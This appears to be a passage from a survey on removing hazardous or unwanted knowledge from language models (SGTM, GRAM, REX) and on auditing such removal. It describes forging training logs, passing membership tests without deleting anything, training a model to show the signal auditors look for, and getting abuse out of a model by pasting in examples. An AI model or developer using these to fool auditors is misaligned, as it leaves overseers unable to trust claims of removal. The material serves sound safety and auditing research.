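SGTM removed biology knowledge about as durably as filtering did. When the researchers trained each model on biology again, the SGTM and strict-filter models needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, and the weak-filter model needed 85 million. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed with RMU needed only 13 million. SGTM appeared more durable partly because its model was slightly worse overall. Compared with filtered models of equal general performance, it took about as long to catch up as the weak-filter model,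 and it recovered faster at first. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the removal was superficial.

In principle, the developer could keep two versions of the model, a complete one for trusted users and one with the designated parameters deleted for everyone else. The strict masks make this difficult, because very few parameters can learn from the labelled text. Before deletion, the SGTM model had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model learns in the first 15% of its training. Looser masks raised this figure to 70%, but 12% remained after deletion, more than with either filter.

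### GRAM

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), by Roland and colleagues, aims to produce several such versions from one training run. Every feedforward layer has a large core block and one small module for each sensitive dataset. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here *h*_in is the layer's input and *Eᵢ* is block *i*. The switch *mᵢ* is 1 if block *i* is on and 0 if it is off. Block 1 is the core and is always on. To remove virology, for instance, a developer sets the virology module's switch to 0 in every layer, or deletes the module.

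During training, a virology paper passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and in the main experiments it also updated the core and the other shared parameters half the time. So GRAM is designed to let some labelled text train the parameters that remain after the module is removed. Roland and colleagues used children's stories sorted by topic to test the effect of this choice. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does at the end of training.

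| Labelled text that updates the core | General stories | Sensitive topics, module on | Sensitive topics, module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting text labelled as sensitive update the core improves the complete model, but more of that text's influence remains after its module is deleted. Keeping the text out of the core entirely is still not quite enough for exact removal, because GRAM also switches on a randomly chosen module for some of the general text. This helps the core work well with or without modules, but it also trains the core and modules together. If a developer turned off both features and the labels were correct, the core would be independent of the sensitive text, but the model would perform somewhat worse.

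Roland and colleagues then tried subjects closer to the real concern. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. They wanted five versions of the model, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each, which required five training runs with filtering. GRAM closely matched all five with a single run that used as much computation as one of them. In the experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.77 on deleted topics, against 0.78 for filtering, and 0.95 on retained topics, against 0.96.

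GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on several at once did not make any of them work worse.

The most relevant test for a developer with an imperfect filter used models with 400 million parameters and labels for only half of the text. Unlabelled text passed through every module and could update any part of the model. With all the modules removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects and 0.96 on general text, while filtering scored 0.85 and 0.99. Good results in this setting required much smaller modules, so a developer would need to know roughly how bad the labels were before choosing a design.

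They also tested a design much like separate experts. They trained a shared model on the text believed to be general, froze it, and trained a small set of added weights for each sensitive subject. With complete labels, this design did about as well as GRAM, although the sets of weights worked less well when several were switched on at once. With half the labels missing, the design scored 0.85 on the deleted subjects, no better than filtering. The shared model had already learned from the unlabelled virology papers, just as the seed model in Branch-Train-Merge learns from any harmful text missed in its corpus.

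Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but did not test this explanation directly. They measured only how well the models predict text, not what anyone could do with them. Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers, says it has not used GRAM in its Claude models or tested it at the scale of frontier models. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

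### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM only help a developer who is about to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* introduces REX (relocating into removable experts), which starts from a finished mixture of experts that has already learned the hazardous material. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text. Add a copy of each as a new expert, and weaken the original by scaling down its output.
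2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router, while general text runs without the new experts and can change only the original ones and the router. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Use RMU to suppress what is left.

The word "relocating" is slightly misleading, because in four of the six main tests the researchers kept the copies fixed during the second step. The copies already contained the hazardous knowledge, and the training mainly removed it from the original experts and taught the router where to send the text.

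The table follows three open-weight models through the process. The scores are from a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gets 25%.

| Stage | Intern-S2 | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 83.2% | 78.9% |
| After the second step, new experts in place | 79.4% | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| New experts deleted | 64.3% | 62.9% | 70.2% |
| After suppression | 29.6% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
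| After ordinary further training | 55.0% | 42.8% | 41.3% |

Deleting the new experts lowered Intern-S2's score by 15 points, whereas deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. But most of the knowledge remained in the original experts, or in parts that REX does not retrain, such as the attention layers. Suppression accounted for most of the fall to 29.6%.

The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material. Before this training, they reattached the new experts so that any updates related to biology would mostly go there, and afterwards they deleted those experts again. Even so, Intern-S2's advantage over guessing rose back to about half of its original size.

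Qwen3.5 resisted the further training better, with its biology score rising from 32.4% to 42.8%. The researchers compared REX with nine methods that change a model's existing parameters. Of those that didn't ruin Qwen3.5's general ability, RMU alone gave the lowest biology score before the further training, 44.1%, but that score then rose to 78.3%, close to the original model's. REX therefore leaves a lot of biology knowledge in the model, but much less than the competing methods do once training continues.

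Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the new experts to reattach, as its developer does. The closest test of this situation gave the same further training to models without those experts. Intern-S2's score rose to 64.6% and Qwen3.5's to 63.0%, almost exactly what they were before suppression (64.3% and 62.9%). In these two models, ordinary training seems to have undone the suppression but not the effect of the deletion. Gemma 4's score rose only to 55.7%, well below its 70.2% before suppression, so the pattern may not be general. Still, a downloader could apparently recover a good deal of knowledge about hazardous biology without having any text about it.

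REX also tried SGTM's masking rule on Intern-S2 without the extra rules for general text and routing. The score after deletion was 68.4%, four points higher than with the full method. Masking keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they had already learned. This is a strong reason to localise knowledge during pretraining if the developer still can.

The process also worsened Intern-S2's performance on subjects close to the hazardous one. By the time suppression was complete, its score on ordinary biology and health questions had fallen from 88.7% to 68.2%, while its score on other subjects had fallen only from 84.4% to 83.2%. But the second step used only about 270 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in pretraining.

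### Compared with separate experts

| Design | Effect of labelled text on what remains | Effect of missed text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | None, if the conditions for exact removal hold | Trains the seed model in full | Several models to run or merge |
| SGTM | Indirect, through joint training | Mostly absorbed in tests | About 5% more computation, weaker complete version |
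| GRAM | Direct, half of the time in the main tests | Partly absorbed in tests | Extra modules, more complicated training |
| REX | Large, since the original model learned from it | Not tested | Damage to related subjects |

Separate experts offer the strongest assurance but work badly when text is mislabelled. If a filter had let a thousand reposts into the seed corpus, SGTM and GRAM would probably reduce the reposts' effect, but neither could be used to prove that no effect remained.

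They also require the developer to train on the unwanted text, as DETER does, so they suit a developer trying to remove dangerous biological knowledge better than a forum member who wants their posts erased.

The forum's hate speech is harder to localise. The experiments with SGTM, GRAM and REX removed a language, academic subjects, code and story topics, but not abuse. If the designated parameters learned from abusive posts, they might also learn slang and ordinary expressions of anger. Deleting those parameters would then make the model worse at understanding both.

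A developer might be able to combine the approaches by using provenance labels to keep the forum's own file out of the seed corpus, and public collections of abuse from elsewhere as the labelled examples for a removable module in the seed model. The module might then absorb forum posts that had reached the seed corpus as reposts, without the developer training the seed model on the forum itself. The papers on SGTM, GRAM and REX do not test this arrangement.

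## How could a developer show that the material is gone?

Outsiders can't see whether a developer's claim that the forum's posts are gone from a model is true. The developer can support the claim with records of how the model was made and tests of how it behaves now. The records include document lists and show which models started as copies or averages of others. For data-level forgetting, the records count for more, because no one can tell from a model's weights which text produced them.

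### Why the weights cannot settle the question

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different data can produce practically the same model. Training programs usually process examples in batches, averaging the changes that each example would make and then applying the average. Suppose one batch has two posts that would raise a parameter by 3 and by 1, and another has two posts that would each raise it by 2. Either batch raises the parameter by 2, so nobody could tell from the result which one the developer used. An exact match is much harder to find across a whole network, but large batches make close matches easier to find because their averages vary less.

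The same problem affects training logs. A log may list the saved model at each step and the batch that led to the next one, so that a checker can repeat any step. Thudi and colleagues forged such steps for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Where a step had used an unwanted image, they drew many random batches without that image and picked the one that gave the closest result. With batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed parameters were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones. A developer could use this method to produce a log without the image and without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can show unlearning only by showing that a suitable procedure took place.

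Most forgeries of this kind are easier to catch than that result suggests. Even a genuine training step gives a slightly different result when repeated, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured this error in four small networks in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times larger at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times larger at a third, coarser level.

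Replacing a single example in a batch of 100, as a developer hiding one member's post would do, was harder to detect. At the coarsest precision, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the ordinary error. The checker also has to know how much error to expect, and repeating a step on a different graphics processor raised the error about tenfold in one test.

### Records made during training

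A developer can make forgery harder by committing to the records in advance, because a forger works backwards from a finished log. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes committing to hashes of all the training examples, along with a list of their sources, before training begins.

Hashes of the documents don't prove that the developer trained on those documents and no others. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own ledger, which links document lists to fingerprints of the model. Nobody can alter the ledger unnoticed, but the ledger doesn't verify that the training ran as recorded.

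Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address this by repeating a random sample of steps while training runs. At each step, a program records fingerprints of the batch and of the model before and after. A random draw, made only after this, decides whether to repeat the step and compare the results. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, a developer who secretly used forum posts in one step would probably escape detection, but one who did so in 300 steps would escape only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In their main tests, on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%.

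A checker could then look for the forum's posts among the fingerprints. The search finds exact runs of tokens, so it would miss a reworded repost. To confirm that a text was absent, the checker would also need access to the training data. Developers of large models rarely publish that data, although a regulator might inspect it privately. The fast version of the system assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

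Liu and Sharma tested ordinary training runs, not the merging of experts. But averaging experts is simple arithmetic, so a checker who has the experts and their recorded shares can repeat the merge with little computation. The developer's records should cover every way the forum's influence could survive deletion, including through mixing weights and any training text that the forum expert generated.

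### What tests of the model can show

Records can't show what a model infers from permitted text or whether it writes abuse, so the developer has to test the model for both.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference model | The two models behave alike on the text tested | The removed text still has influence, or the models differ for another reason, such as chance |
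| Question set | The model did not give the information when asked in these ways | The model knows or can infer the information, whatever its source |
| Membership test (was this document in training?) | This test could not tell the removed documents from unused ones | The documents probably still have influence, if a reference model passes the same test |
| Relearning test | The model needs about as much text as a reference model to learn the subject | The model probably still has knowledge that it had stopped showing |

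Membership tests are the most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a particular document, but they work poorly on large pretrained models. They typically look for signs that the model predicts the document unusually well. Some earlier tests seemed to work because the training documents differed from the comparison documents in other ways. One benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Without using the language model, a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

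*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training text, so documents from before and after the save were alike except that the saved model had trained only on the earlier ones. None of six published tests did significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A developer could therefore pass any of these tests without deleting anything.

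Stronger tests exist, but they require training many reference models. Hayes and Shumailov (2025) tried this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* with models of up to 1 billion parameters and still scored below 0.7 in practical settings. Near-copies are a further problem, because an unused text may overlap heavily with the training text, and a reworded training document may keep its sensitive content without matching the original (*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, 2026).

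Even when a membership test can detect something, its score must be compared with a reference model's. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 records and retrained them without 200 of those records. A test comparing the removed records with unused ones should have scored about 0.5 on the retrained models, which had not been fine-tuned on either set. For one model and a set of book extracts, the score was 0.257. The removed and unused extracts came from different groups of books, and the test partly detected that difference. When both came from the same group, the score rose to 0.523.

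A badly damaged model can also pass the test. One method trains a model to predict the unwanted records badly and the rest well. At an aggressive setting, it scored 0.501 on the corrected test, which looks like near-perfect forgetting, but the model had broken down in two of three runs. Gulati and Wunder therefore also require that predictions worsen mainly on the removed records and that the model stays useful. On the dataset where the membership test was valid, no approximate method they tried met all three requirements, while retraining met them in all three runs.

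*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership tests to calculate a minimum for the influence that remains after unlearning. This is a sensible use of the tests because a high minimum shows that unlearning failed, but a low one may only mean that the test was weak.

Comparing a model with a reference model avoids some of these problems, but other training can distort the result. Gulati and Wunder updated their fine-tuned models on 200 new records without deleting anything. That update alone worsened predictions on the 200 records due for removal, by 6–13% of the amount that full retraining did. A developer should therefore make the comparison before any routine update, or give the reference model the same update. A fair reference model is also hard to build. The DEMix team, for example, had to add a domain of old books to its reference model.

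Question sets have a different weakness. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, scored eleven unlearning methods on forgetting, keeping other abilities, hiding which data someone had removed, and giving the provider a measurable sign of the removal. None did well on all four. The team then added two steps that improved the scores:

1. If the sign of removal was weak, they trained the model specifically to strengthen it.
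2. They had the original model draft each answer, and rejected drafts that the audit measure would flag.

With both steps, the forgetting scores came close to those of a model retrained without the data. But the original model, which had forgotten nothing, was still writing the answers. This may be acceptable if the developer only wants to control behaviour on its own servers. The result also shows that a good score on a question set can't prove the knowledge is gone from the system, and that a developer can train a model to produce the sign an auditor looks for.

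Relearning tests are better at exposing suppressed knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, the suppressed model relearned biology much faster than the filtered ones. To judge whether a model relearns quickly, the developer has to run the same test on a reference model. If the developer is trying to honour an erasure request, the obvious test is also a problem because it would train a copy of the model on the posts the developer promised to stop using.

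### What 1,000 harmless answers prove

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 independent prompts at random from parents' questions, and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of answers to such questions are harmful. If parents ask a million questions a day, this still allows for nearly 3,000 harmful answers a day. The developer would need to test about 300,000 prompts without a failure to lower the bound to 0.001%.

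The prompts have to be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 10 questions, each reworded 100 times, the developer might have little more than 10 independent tests, for which the bound is 26%. The reviewers also have to recognise harmful answers. If they miss one in five, the bound for 1,000 independent prompts rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%.

The bound doesn't apply to someone who is deliberately looking for a harmful answer. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 quotes the opening of an old forum thread, and the model continues half of these with abuse. Over all prompts, the rate of abuse is only 0.05%, well within the bound, and a test of 1,000 random prompts would find no abuse about 61% of the time. But a person who knows the trick will succeed about half the time. Someone searching for such a trick can also use each answer to improve the next prompt. The developer should therefore also ask skilled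 people to try to make the model fail. If they can't, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish a limit on what someone else might find.

### Auditing the forum deletion

Suppose the developer trained forum, medical and news experts directly from the seed model. A family health expert then started as a mix of 70% medical expert and 30% forum expert, and a later schools expert started as an equal mix of the family health and news experts. The developer has deleted the forum expert and now wants to describe accurately what remains.

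The developer uses the records to find which experts were built from the forum expert. The forum expert contributed 30% of the family health expert's starting point and, through the family health expert, 15% of the schools expert's. The developer restarts the family health expert from the medical expert alone and retrains it, then rebuilds the schools expert's starting point using the new family health expert and retrains that too. The developer also checks whether the forum expert wrote any of the other experts' training text.

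The developer rebuilds the averaged model by working out new shares without the forum expert and averaging the remaining experts again. Recording the order of addition is useful because a different order could change the rounding and give a checker a slightly different model with a completely different hash.

Provenance labels show that the forum's own file never entered the seed corpus. The developer then searches the seed corpus and the remaining experts' text for exact and near copies, and finds that the seed corpus contains 40 forum posts that other websites had reposted. To estimate what the search misses, the developer could reword 200 forum posts and add them to a copy of the corpus used only for this check. If the search finds 150 of them, it probably misses about a quarter of copies reworded that way.

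**Small models can help estimate whether the 40 reposts matter.** Removing the reposts properly would mean retraining the seed model and every expert. The developer can instead run the whole recipe at a small size in three versions: with the forum, without the forum but with the reposts, and with neither. Each version needs several runs, because chance also makes models differ. If a test can't distinguish the first version from the third, it is too weak to use on the full model. The difference between the second and third versions estimates the effect of the reposts. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, since near-copies mattered more to larger models in the study of viral proteins.

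The developer could test the full model's behaviour by asking it 1,000 randomly chosen questions from parents and having a separate team try to make it produce the old sleeping advice and the abuse. Suppose the random questions produce no harmful sleeping advice, but the team gets the model to produce abuse by pasting in examples of it.

The evidence would then support a statement like this:

> We have deleted the expert trained on the forum and retrained the two experts that descended from it. We trained no part of version 4 on the file of posts we collected from the forum, but its seed corpus contains copies of at least 40 of those posts from other websites. We asked version 4 a random sample of 1,000 parents' questions, and it never recommended putting a baby to sleep on its stomach. We are 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 0.3% of answers to such questions. Users can still get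 it to write abuse by supplying examples.

This might satisfy a parent worried about bad advice, but it should not satisfy a member who asked for erasure and whose post is among the 40. To honour that request at the data level, the developer would have to remove the post from the seed corpus and retrain the seed model and all the experts.
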